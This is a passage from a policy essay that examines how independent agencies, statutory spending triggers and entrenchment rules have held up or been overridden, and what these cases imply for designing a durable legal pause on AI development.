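The Fed's exemption rests on history. The Court considers the Fed the successor to the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which were largely free of presidential control. Roberts also recalled that Congress printed so much money early in the Revolutionary War that it realised it would have to "tie its own hands" and let a bank control the currency. That is the argument for a commitment device, but the Court distinguished the Fed from the FTC by its history, which an AI agency would not share. Housing an AI agency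 inside the Fed might not help either, because the Court declined in a footnote to endorse giving the Fed regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

The Court did not define the limits of executive power or rule on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the status of lower-ranking officials, whom agency heads appoint, is unclear.

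### The dissents, and Cook's position since

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters in *Slaughter*, argued that the Constitution doesn't mention a general power of dismissal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built dozens of agencies in reliance on the 1935 ruling. She also pointed out that agencies' other protections depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can defeat a rule that reserves seats for both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a fixed term at any time. The FTC, designed for five commissioners, had two when she wrote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dissenters also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

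The four dissenters in *Cook* had different objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Justice Thomas considered the alleged fraud sufficient cause for removal and would have struck down the Fed's removal protection if he had needed to decide the question. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the Court was settling novel questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the case's scope and saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

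*Cook* also allowed the president to try again with a proper procedure, and he has. In August 2026 the White House wrote to Cook that Trump was considering dismissing her, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. In October Trump set up a committee of three administration officials, including his chief economic adviser, to recommend whether there is cause to remove her. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the committee's closed hearing. Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer calls the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

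Cook's case is a real test of a commitment device, because the president wanted to remove her and she is still in office more than a year later. But her protection now depends on what the courts accept as cause for removal, and other governors have seen what can happen to those who oppose the president.

### What protection an American AI agency could have

An agency that licensed large training runs, wrote binding safety rules or fined developers would exercise executive power as the Court describes it. The president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will, even if the statute that created it prohibited this. In the pause example, the government overrules its agency if its loss from doing so would be less than 2.5. Before June 2026, that loss included the risk of defeat in court. Now it includes only the political damage and the difficulty of getting replacements through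 the Senate.

Congress could still use two options that the Congressional Research Service mentions. Quorum rules stop an agency from acting with too few members, and supermajority voting can require the consent of a member from the minority party. Both make it harder for an agency to act, so their effect on a pause depends on what happens when it doesn't.

Suppose a five-member AI commission needs four votes for any decision and the president fires two members. The remaining three cannot make any decisions. If the law forbids large training runs without the commission's licence, the deadlock prolongs the pause, but if developers may train until the commission votes to stop them, it prevents one. A president who wants faster development would therefore have a reason to fill the empty seats with allies under the first law and leave them empty under the second.

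A ban on unlicensed AI training would still need someone to enforce it. The Supreme Court treats the decision whether to sue a lawbreaker as a core executive power, so a president could leave the ban in place and tell officials not to pursue violations.

A body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of keeping its protection from dismissal. The Court distinguished such work from executive power because it can help Congress make laws, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. An AI inspectorate that reported to Congress might therefore keep that protection, but it could not order a pause.

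These limits apply only to the US federal government. A country without such a constitutional rule could protect its AI regulator from dismissal, although its legislature could usually repeal that protection.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may be the closest American model for an AI safety agency, because nobody can legally build or run a commercial nuclear power plant without its licence. Congress created it in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, since one agency had been doing both. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Fees from the industry cover most of its budget, but Congress sets the total.

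Pressure to move faster came from both parties. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 Trump went much further, signing an executive order that required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and reconsider its standards for radiation exposure. A companion order promoted test reactors that the Department of Energy could authorise without an NRC licence.

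In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran to 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The protection against removal without cause failed while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, a year before the Supreme Court struck down the equivalent protection at the FTC in *Slaughter*. In her dissent, Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence altogether.

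The NRC has sped up its reviews, and in December 2025 it completed its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Faster reviews are not necessarily worse, and critics had long considered the agency too slow, so this is not evidence that political pressure has made reactors less safe. But the case shows that a president who wanted a different pace could set deadlines, remove a commissioner and open another route to approval without changing the agency's statute. An AI agency would be exposed to all three measures, and the third could be the easiest to use if a defence or energy department ran its own training projects.

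### The Medicare board that never met

In 2010 Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Members of Congress had often promised savings and then protected the doctors and hospitals that stood to lose. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a target rate, the board had to propose cuts, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed an alternative, normally one that saved as much.

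On paper, the board had almost every protection. Its 15 members would serve six-year terms, the president could remove them only for neglect or malfeasance, and the law provided $15 million a year for its work without a new vote. But no president ever nominated a member, and Congress soon took back much of the money. Opponents said the board would ration care, although the law forbade this. The law also forbade cutting benefits or raising premiums, so most of the savings would have had to come from those Medicare pays.

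The mechanism could still work with an empty board, because the law required the health secretary to write the proposal if the board failed to. This kept the savings possible but moved the decision from an independent body to a member of the president's cabinet. The actuary never found that spending growth had crossed the threshold, so nobody had to propose anything.

In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, and Congress did so in a budget law the following February. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that abolition would cost $17.5 billion over ten years, so it expected the board to save money eventually, but Congress abolished the board before it could. This case fits McCallum's objection that a government can undo the delegation it sets up.

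Opponents had eight years to organise between the law's passage and its repeal, and the board had not yet produced any savings to defend. An agency set up now to impose an AI pause later would have the same problem, because it would have known opponents from the start and no record of preventing accidents.

### Base closure commissions

The military base closure commissions had fewer protections than the Medicare board and achieved far more. The Pentagon had more bases than it needed, but each one provided jobs in some legislator's district. A 1977 law added notice and environmental requirements that helped local members of Congress block closures, and for the next decade the Pentagon closed almost no major bases.

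The base-closure commissions avoided separate fights over each base. Under the procedure used from 1991, the defence secretary proposed a list based on published criteria, and the commission held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list, but could send it back once. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject it as a whole. The president could veto that rejection, so Congress might need two-thirds of each chamber to block the list.

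All five base-closure lists, from 1988 to 2005, took effect. The first four closed 97 major bases. The closest vote to reject a list, in 2005, failed in the House by 324 to 85. Opponents could not stop closures in court either, since the Supreme Court refused in 1994 to review the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard.

These margins make the commissions look stronger than they were. Most members of Congress wanted some closures, and those without a base on the list had little reason to reject it. The procedure constrained the minority whose bases were listed, but it was never tested against a majority that wanted to abandon the plan.

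Two later episodes come closer to such a test. In 1995 President Clinton accepted a list that closed large air force maintenance depots in California and Texas, but tried to keep the jobs there by handing the work to private contractors. Many in Congress saw this as political interference and refused to authorise another round for years. Since 2005 the Pentagon has repeatedly asked for a new round, but Congress has refused. Each round needed a new law, so when Congress no longer wanted closures, it could decline to pass one and didn't have to override anything.

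For an AI slowdown, the whole-list vote would suit a package of limits that affected many companies or regions a little, because each legislator could accept a local loss in exchange for others doing the same. It would protect a single pause less well once most legislators opposed it. The short deadline could still help by leaving opponents only a few weeks to assemble a majority.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

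The Climate Change Committee has only advisory powers. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it recommends a limit on British emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead. The government proposes the limit and Parliament approves it. If the government's figure differs from the committee's, it has to publish its reasons. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

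British governments set each of the first six limits at the level the committee recommended. The fourth, which covers 2023 to 2027, came under the most pressure. The Treasury worried about its cost to industry, and the government agreed to it in 2011 only on condition that it could review the limit later. The Act lets a government change a limit only if circumstances have changed significantly, and the government must get the committee's advice first. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a looser limit, and in 2014 the government kept the original one.

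In this case, the committee's advice helped preserve a plan that part of the government wanted to weaken. It could do so because the Act distinguished a change in circumstances from a change of mind and gave the committee a formal role in judging which had occurred. A similar clause in an AI law could require a government to ask an independent body whether the evidence had changed before cancelling a pause.

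The committee has had less influence over the policies that would meet the limits. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, and the committee could only criticise the delay. The next government restored the earlier date. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts Britain needed to meet its 2030 target. Governments found it easier to set limits that their successors would have to meet than to impose costs themselves, as present bias predicts.

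The political agreement behind the Act has also weakened. Parliament passed it in 2008 with almost no opposition, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, which would need only an ordinary majority.

### Which protections held

The table compares these bodies with the FTC and the Fed.

| Body | Fixed terms | Dismissal only for cause | Own funding | Power to decide | Result |
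|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 7 years | In statute until the Court struck it down | No | Yes | President fired two commissioners |
| Federal Reserve | 14 years | Yes, upheld by the Court | Yes | Yes | Cook still in office |
| NRC | 5 years | In statute, now doubtful | Industry fees, but Congress sets the budget | Yes | President fired a commissioner and set deadlines |
| Medicare board | 6 years | In statute | Yes, but Congress cut it | Yes, unless Congress found other savings | Never staffed, then abolished |
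| Base closure commissions | One round | No | No | Yes, unless Congress rejected the list | All five lists took effect |
| Climate Change Committee | Yes | Broad grounds, such as unfitness | No | No | Limits followed, policies often short of them |

Fixed terms failed wherever the president could ignore or defeat the rule on dismissal. The FTC commissioners and Hanson all had years left to serve. Protection from dismissal held only at the Fed, where a court enforced it and kept Cook in her post during the lawsuit. Staying in office during a lawsuit would also matter at an AI agency, because a commissioner who wins her case after two years may return when the disputed training run is already over.

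Guaranteed funding did little to protect the Medicare board, because Congress could take back the money it had granted. The Fed's funding is more secure because its budget is outside congressional control, but Congress could change the law that provides for this. Neither kind of funding protects an agency from a president who can fire the officials who spend the money.

Giving agencies the power to decide had the most uneven results. The base commissions used this power successfully, but it made the Medicare board a target. The commissions worked quickly, disbanded after each round and imposed losses on a few districts, while the board would have been permanent and would have affected health providers everywhere. The Climate Change Committee may have lasted partly because it left the hard decisions to ministers. Six bodies are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since the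 politics of bases, health care and climate differ.

### The case for and against insulation

Supporters of insulated agencies argue that some decisions suffer when they depend on who is in office this year. Alexander Hamilton wanted the first national bank to have private directors so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", a phrase Roberts quotes in *Cook*. Sotomayor adds that a president who controls a regulator can use it to reward allies and punish enemies. A president who controlled an agency that decides which companies may train the most powerful AI models would have an obvious opportunity to do both.

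The objection to independent agencies is that voters cannot remove the people who make the decisions. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that dividing power also divides accountability, because people no longer know whom to blame when an agency does badly. He also doubted that such agencies escape politics, since independence from the president often makes them more obedient to Congress. Gorsuch, who agreed with him, observed that even technical experts usually must choose between competing values when they make policy. For AI, those choices would include how much medical progress or military advantage to give up for a smaller risk of disaster.

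Sotomayor replied that the agencies were never free of elected control. Presidents usually chose their chairs and influenced their budgets, and the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. This is a good answer on legitimacy, but it weakens the claim that such an agency would hold a present-biased government to a planned pause, because the government could use the same influence to avoid it.

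The second national bank shows that an independent institution may not survive if it loses public support. The president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, saying that it served the rich at the expense of farmers and labourers, and then easily won re-election. The country had no central bank for almost 80 years, and Roberts puts much of the blame for the financial panics of that period on Jackson's campaign.

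Some of this conflict disappears if elected politicians choose the goal and the agency only applies it. Congress decided that the military should close bases and approved the procedure, while the commissions chose which bases to close. Parliament set Britain's long-term emissions target, and the committee advises on the path to it. An AI law could set how much risk the country will accept and leave an agency to judge whether a particular model exceeds it. This division would be harder to maintain than with military bases, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous a given model is, and an agency that chooses between their estimates also chooses how cautious to be.

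## Case histories of automatic triggers in statutes

A legislature can also write the consequence of missing a goal into the statute itself, without using an agency. The US Congress has done this mostly to control its own budget. Its usual penalty is the sequester, an across-the-board spending cut that the president must order when the budget breaks a stated limit. Several of these cuts came due after Congress had stopped wanting them, so they directly test whether a trigger binds.

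### The deficit limits of 1985

In December 1985, with the deficit above $200 billion, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. It set a falling limit on the deficit, from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 (which began in October 1985) to zero in fiscal 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, the president had to cut spending by the whole excess, half from defence and half from other programmes. In most years, the excess had to be more than $10 billion to trigger cuts. Social Security and several programmes for poor people were exempt.

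Congress assigned the task of triggering the cuts to the Comptroller General, who headed its auditing office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power in this way. The first cuts were already in force, and Congress voted within weeks to confirm them. In 1987 it gave the task to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), who works for the president.

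The same 1987 law raised the deficit limit for fiscal 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the balanced budget by two years, to 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). The new limit fell by only $8 billion for fiscal 1989, the last budget Congress passed under President Reagan, and by $36 billion in each of the next three years. Congress kept the plan to balance the budget but left most of the deficit reduction to the next president's term.

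OMB's deficit forecast for fiscal 1989 was half a billion dollars below the level that would have triggered cuts under the new limit. The original limit would have required cuts of about $73 billion.

Presidents ordered three sequesters under the deficit limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*. The first, of $11.7 billion, took full effect. A budget agreement cancelled the second, of $20 billion, after two months. Congress reduced the third from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. In those three years the actual deficit exceeded the limit by an average of about $60 billion.

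One reason for the gap is that the law tested a forecast, not the actual deficit. OMB took a "snapshot" of the expected deficit, so the government could pass the test by selling assets or delaying payments. In October 1989 OMB forecast a deficit of $116.1 billion for fiscal 1990. The actual deficit was $220.4 billion, and the law had no penalty for exceeding the forecast.

A year later the forecast required cuts of $83.4 billion, about a third of all non-exempt defence and domestic spending. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed instead on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. In practice, they also replaced the deficit limits with annual spending caps and a pay-as-you-go rule for new laws.

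### The Budget Control Act of 2011

The Budget Control Act capped the spending that Congress votes on every year and set up a committee of legislators to find further savings. If Congress didn't enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings from the committee by January 2012, the caps would automatically fall until 2021, and a sequester would automatically cut mandatory spending, which continues under standing laws such as the one governing Medicare. The committee failed to agree, and the cuts took effect in March 2013, two months late and $24 billion smaller than planned.

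Congress then loosened the caps in four two-year deals. The table shows the combined defence and non-defence caps from the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Original cap ($bn) | After the automatic cut ($bn) | After later deals ($bn) | Share of the cut restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 | 42% |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 994 | 1,013 | 21% |
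| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,066 | 55% |
| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 | 33% |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 | 157% |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,092 | 1,244 | 169% |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,120 | 1,289 | 192% |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,146 | 1,299 | 174% |

From 2018, the caps were higher than they would have been without the automatic cut. Three of the four deals also restored more funding in their first year than in their second, as one would expect if legislators mind immediate cuts most.

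Congress could also get around the caps without changing them, by labelling spending as emergency or war funding. Nearly $2 trillion escaped the caps over ten years, mostly in these two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023). Even so, spending in every year from 2012 to 2019 was below what forecasters had projected before the Act. The caps probably account for some of the difference, but the projection assumed that most spending, including spending on wars that were winding down, would keep pace with inflation.

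The sequester of mandatory spending has lasted much better. It will cut $38.2 billion in fiscal 2027, including $27.4 billion from a 2 per cent cut to Medicare and some other health programmes, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Report to the Congress on the BBEDCA 251A Sequestration* (2026). Congress suspended the Medicare cut for almost two years during the pandemic, but it has repeatedly extended the sequester, from 2021 to 2032 for most programmes and into 2033 for Medicare. It often did so in the laws that raised the caps, because a cut ten years away counts as a saving that offsets spending now.

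### Medicare's formula for doctors' fees

In 1997 Congress set a target for Medicare's spending on doctors. If spending exceeded the target, a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate cut doctors' fees in later years to recover the excess. Spending first exceeded the target in 2002, and fees fell by 4.8 per cent. Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to override the formula, some of them for only a month, and fees never fell under it again (Congressional Research Service, *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments*, 2015).

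The overrides made the next cut larger. The original law limited fee cuts to 7 per cent a year, so recovering the growing excess would have taken ever longer. From 2006 Congress wrote each override so that, when it expired, fees would drop at once to the level they would have reached without it. This lowered the official cost of each postponement, because the estimate assumed that doctors would lose the money afterwards. It also produced scheduled cuts of 27.4 per cent for 2012 and 26.5 per cent for 2013. By then most observers knew the cuts would never happen, according to Brookings' *Three cheers for logrolling* (2015).

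Three overrides expired in 2010 before Congress passed the next one. Medicare must wait at least two weeks before paying a claim, which gave Congress time to act in the first two cases. In the third, Congress raised the fees retroactively. It repealed the formula in April 2015.

Congress had good reason to repeal Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate formula. The formula cut every doctor's fees when doctors as a group spent too much, so a doctor gained nothing by ordering fewer tests. But Congress overrode it for 12 years before agreeing on a replacement, and most of the overrides only postponed the cuts.

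### Statutory pay-as-you-go

Under the pay-as-you-go rule of 1990, Congress had to offset new tax cuts and mandatory spending, or a sequester (automatic spending cuts) would recover the difference. No sequester took place. When one was due for fiscal 2001, Congress told OMB to reset the running total to zero, and in 2002 it did the same for all later years.

Congress brought the rule back in 2010. OMB now keeps two scorecards of what new laws add to the deficit, averaged over five and ten years. If either shows a debit when Congress finishes its annual session, the president has 14 days to order a sequester of nonexempt mandatory spending.

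The automatic spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act have never taken effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 measures whose effects Congress kept at least partly off the scorecards and five laws that erased existing balances. Together they removed $17.1 trillion from the ten-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025.

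Congress's handling of recent debits looks very much like procrastination. In December 2022, it moved the debits for 2023 and 2024 to 2025 (Lynch 2026). In December 2024, it erased them. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, then created a much larger debit. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* puts it at $529 billion for the first year, enough for a sequester of up to $200 billion.

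The latest waiver came in November 2025, when the law that ended a 43-day government shutdown set both scorecards to zero. OMB therefore reported in the Federal Register (2026) that no sequester was necessary.

### Three European triggers

Britain's fuel duty escalator was a promise to raise the tax on petrol and diesel faster than inflation every year. A Conservative government introduced it in 1993 at 3 percentage points above inflation and soon raised that to 5, and a Labour government raised it to 6 in 1997. Fuel duty rose as planned in every budget from late 1993 to March 1999. But these governments wanted the revenue, so they might have raised the tax without the promise. When oil prices climbed in 1999, the Labour chancellor, Gordon Brown, abandoned the escalator. Labour announced another series of above-inflation rises in 2009, and the next government cancelled the remaining ones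 in 2011. From then until the end of 2025, no government raised the main rate, and one cut it by 5 pence in 2022.

Switzerland has charged a carbon levy on heating oil, gas and coal since 2008. Regulations set emission targets for particular years, and the levy rises if emissions from these fuels exceed the target. It went up from 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide to 36 in 2010, 60 in 2014, 84 in 2016, 96 in 2018 and 120 in 2022. The last increase came after emissions in 2020 were about 31 per cent below their 1990 level, narrowly missing the target of 33 per cent.

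The levy has now reached the legal maximum of 120 francs. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the maximum to 210, and the law in force since 2025 leaves the levy unchanged. Politicians and voters let every scheduled increase go ahead but declined to authorise further ones.

Sweden's state pension has a "brake" that parliament adopted in 2001. If the system's liabilities exceed its assets, pensions grow more slowly than wages until the balance recovers. The financial crisis triggered the brake, and pensions fell by 3 per cent in 2010, 4.3 per cent in 2011 and 2.7 per cent in 2014. Parliament had reduced the first cut from roughly 4.5 per cent by averaging the value of the pension funds over three years, and the government lowered pensioners' taxes. A later reform kept the brake but weakened it, limiting it to a third of any shortfall at a time.

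### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Condition | Automatic measure | How often due | How often it took effect | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit limits of 1985 | Forecast deficit above the limit | Across-the-board cut | For four fiscal years | Once in full, once in part, once for two months | Looser limits, then replacement in 1990 |
| Budget Control Act, caps | No $1.2 trillion savings law | Lower caps | Every year, 2013–2021 | Partly until 2017 | Four deals, plus emergency and war labels |
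| Budget Control Act, mandatory spending | The same | Sequester, 2% for Medicare | Every year since 2013 | Every year | Medicare cut suspended in the pandemic |
| Medicare doctors' fees | Spending above target | Lower fees | Every year from 2002 | Once | 17 laws, then repeal |
| Pay-as-you-go, 2010 | Debit on a scorecard | Sequester of mandatory spending | Never formally, because Congress changed the scorecards | Never | Exclusions, delays and erased balances |
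| British fuel duty escalator | A new budget year | Tax rise above inflation | Every year | Every budget from late 1993 to March 1999 | Abandoned in 1999, later version cancelled in 2011 |
| Swiss carbon levy | Emissions above target | Higher levy | Five times | Five times | None, but no further rises |
| Swedish pension brake | Liabilities above assets | Slower pension growth | 2010–2017 | Throughout, with three cuts in cash terms | New averaging rule, tax cuts, weaker brake |

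### Why some triggers held

In these cases, triggers tended to take effect when the sudden loss was small. The Medicare sequester cuts payments by 2 per cent, and the Swedish brake never cut pensions by more than 4.3 per cent in a year. A rise of 24 francs in the Swiss levy adds about 6 centimes to a litre of heating oil. The cuts that Congress refused were often very large, such as a third of defence spending or a quarter of doctors' fees.

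However, the large cuts to doctors' fees were partly a result of earlier overrides. The cut due in 2003, which Congress cancelled, was only about as large as the one that had just taken effect. A law that tightens an AI computing cap in small annual steps would face the same problem if skipped steps accumulated. After five postponements, the legislature would have to impose six steps at once in the sixth year or postpone again. Letting skipped steps lapse would avoid this, but it would also give legislators less reason not to skip them.

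The concentration of the losers explains less. Doctors are well organised, and they defeated the fee formula year after year. But from 2013 the sequester cut Medicare's payments to the same doctors by 2 per cent, and Congress left that cut alone until the pandemic. Since both cases involved the same profession and programme, the size of the cut probably mattered more. Swedish pensioners and British motorists are both large, scattered groups, but only the motorists escaped. Concentration may still have helped the Swiss levy, because energy-intensive companies could be exempted if they committed to cutting their emissions. A similar exemption for the few leading AI developers would defeat the purpose of an AI slowdown.

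It also matters whether the trigger keeps running when nobody acts, though less than the theory suggests. The fuel duty escalator was the weakest device in this respect, because the duty is a fixed number of pence and stayed frozen unless Parliament passed a new act to raise it. Something similar happened in the United States after *Bowsher v. Synar*, when a sequester temporarily needed Congress's approval. Congress confirmed the cuts already in force, but in August 1987 it postponed the vote on new cuts until it had rewritten the limits.

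With pay-as-you-go, by contrast, inaction would lead to cuts, but Congress has still avoided every one of them because a waiver takes only a few lines and can go into a law that has to pass anyway. In November 2025, for example, a senator who wanted to keep the trigger would have had to vote to keep the government closed. A single law in January 2013 delayed the Budget Control Act's cuts, postponed a cut in doctors' fees and kept $3.9 trillion off the ten-year pay-as-you-go scorecard.

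A government could cancel an AI pause just as easily by attaching the cancellation to an urgent budget law. An AI trigger would be safer if the legislature could cancel it only in a separate bill. The legislature could waive that requirement too, but it would then have to defend both the waiver and the cancellation.

Who wants the penalty to happen also matters. Republicans passed the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 with a simple majority in the Senate, but waiving pay-as-you-go took 60 votes, so they needed some Democrats. Democrats could have blocked the waiver, but the sequester would have taken money from Medicare and farm programmes and left the tax cuts in place, so they had little reason to want it. Supporters of an AI slowdown would have more reason to defend a trigger that paused AI development than one that punished a missed safety deadline by cutting an AI safety agency's budget.

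Disputable numbers mainly helped governments that wanted to avoid a trigger's effects without openly overriding it. The deficit limits of 1985 depended on forecasts, and optimistic forecasts kept the cuts small. The Swiss levy depends on past emissions recorded in official statistics, and every increase went ahead. But Congress has openly overridden triggers even when the numbers were clear. Nobody seriously disputed that Medicare had overspent its target for doctors, and Congress voted to ignore it. The pay-as-you-go scorecards are precise to the million, and Congress ordered OMB to write zero. For AI, this favours a trigger based on something that has already happened, such as a completed training run above a certain size, over one based on a forecast of what the next model will be able to do. Such a trigger would prevent quiet evasion, but legislators could still repeal it.

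Eight triggers, five of them American, are not enough to show which factor matters most. The Swiss levy and Swedish brake also had features that the others lacked, which could explain why they lasted. The Swiss government returns about two-thirds of the levy to residents and businesses, and the main Swedish parties had negotiated the pension reform together and kept meeting to manage it.

### Did overridden triggers force a bargain?

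Supporters of triggers reply that the number of overrides is the wrong measure. Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the 1985 Act, said later that its aim was never a sequester but "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". On this view, a cancelled trigger has succeeded if the legislature adopts something equally effective in its place. Readers can check this against the laws that Congress passed instead.

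The deals of 1987 and 1990 support the argument. In 1987 Congress replaced a $20 billion sequester with laws that saved about $34 billion in the same year, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates. The stock market crash of 19 October, the day before Reagan issued the first order for those cuts, also pushed the two sides towards a deal. The 1990 agreement saved an average of $100 billion a year, more than the $83.4 billion sequester it replaced. But in 1989 Congress cut the sequester by more than two-thirds, and even with its other savings, the deficit stayed far above the limit.

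Some advocates claimed that the Gramm-Rudman Act had achieved more. In April 1990, *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* (Mitchell, 1990) credited the Act with slowing the growth of federal spending to 1.4 per cent a year after inflation, from 4 per cent in the early 1980s. That comparison cannot separate the Act's effect from that of the end of Reagan's military build-up, and it predates the $220.4 billion deficit for 1990.

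The strongest evidence for the bargaining argument comes from the Medicare fee formula. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, finds in *Actually, The SGR Has Slowed Health Care Cost Growth* that Congress offset 120 of the first 123 months of postponement with equivalent savings, almost all in health care. The Committee (2015) put the total cost of the postponements by March 2015 at $175 billion and the savings at $165 billion. Doctors' fees also rose by only 0.7 per cent a year, while their costs rose by 1.8 per cent.

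These figures depend on which savings are matched to which costs. The postponements were always part of larger laws that also increased other spending, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear who paid for them. For example, the committee counted the savings in the law of January 2013 as an offset, although that law increased the debt overall. It also projected many savings beyond the ten years that official estimates cover. Still, even half of the claimed savings would be far more than one would expect from the formula's single cut.

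The bargain ended when Congress repealed the formula. The threat of cuts had produced savings while Congress was postponing them a few months at a time. The repeal law cost $214 billion over ten years, according to ENTtoday, and Congress offset only $73 billion of this and borrowed the rest, about two-thirds of the total.

Events ran in the opposite order under the Budget Control Act. The threat of automatic cuts failed to produce a bargain in 2011, and the cuts took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* notes that the laws that loosened the act in January and December 2013 contained offsetting savings. Later deals offset less of their cost. The 2019 deal raised the caps by $321 billion over two years and extended the mandatory sequester by two years, which would save about $41 billion at the 2020 rate. Its few other offsets fell far short of covering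 the difference.

Pay-as-you-go gives the bargaining argument almost no support. When Congress erased the ten-year balances of $2.4 trillion in 2024 and $4.4 trillion in 2025, it adopted no comparable savings. The rule may have discouraged some costly bills before anyone introduced them, and there would be no record of those, but it did not discourage the largest ones.

Congress made the most substantial bargains when a deadline was near and it could not easily cancel the cuts. The bargains also depended on measuring the cuts and their replacements in the same unit, dollars. When Congress postponed a $10 billion fee cut, anyone could check whether the replacement saved $10 billion. A legislature that cancelled an AI pause might offer safety tests or inspections instead, but nobody could calculate whether these reduced the risk as much. A statute could reduce this problem by listing acceptable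 substitutes in advance, such as a lower computing cap for a longer period. Legislators who wanted to drop the pause would then have to choose from the list or openly repeal the law.

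## Case histories of sunset clauses, entrenchment and legislated moratoria

Congress could cancel its budget triggers because they were in ordinary laws, which any later Congress can repeal. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, quote the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors" and note that the US Supreme Court treats it as an axiom. The rule is even broader in Britain, where no written constitution limits Parliament. A government that wants to stop its successors, or itself a year later, from cancelling a planned AI pause has to find a way around this rule.

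### Ways round the rule

The surest way to entrench a plan is to put it in the constitution, as Germany and Switzerland did with their debt brakes, but that takes far more support than passing an ordinary law.

A legislature can also use its own procedure to make a decision harder to reverse. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) uses the example of a Congress that wants to keep the capital where it is. It could limit when members may introduce a bill to move the capital, require hearings first, or demand a supermajority at some stages. Even opponents of entrenchment accept some rules of this kind. But each chamber controls its own rules, and simple majorities in the Senate removed the 60-vote hurdle for nominations in 2013 and 2017.

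Governments can also commit themselves by contract. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress withdrew it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but that the government owed the banks damages. That ruling came seven years after the breach. A similar contract would do little to hold a present-biased government to an AI pause, because such a government would give little weight to damages so far in the future.

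The 2010 law that created the Medicare board described earlier included a supermajority clause. The clause let Congress end the board through a resolution introduced by 1 February 2017 and approved by three-fifths of all members of each chamber. No such resolution passed, but a year later Congress abolished the board in an ordinary budget law, which received 240 votes in the House, about 20 short of three-fifths.

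### Should a legislature be able to bind its successors?

Posner and Vermeule think the courts should drop the rule against legislative entrenchment. They argue that nothing in the US Constitution forbids a statute that limits what later legislatures may do on the same subject. Legislatures already constrain their successors when they borrow money or start a war, and few people consider that unconstitutional. Entrenchment would also let a legislature make promises that people could rely on.

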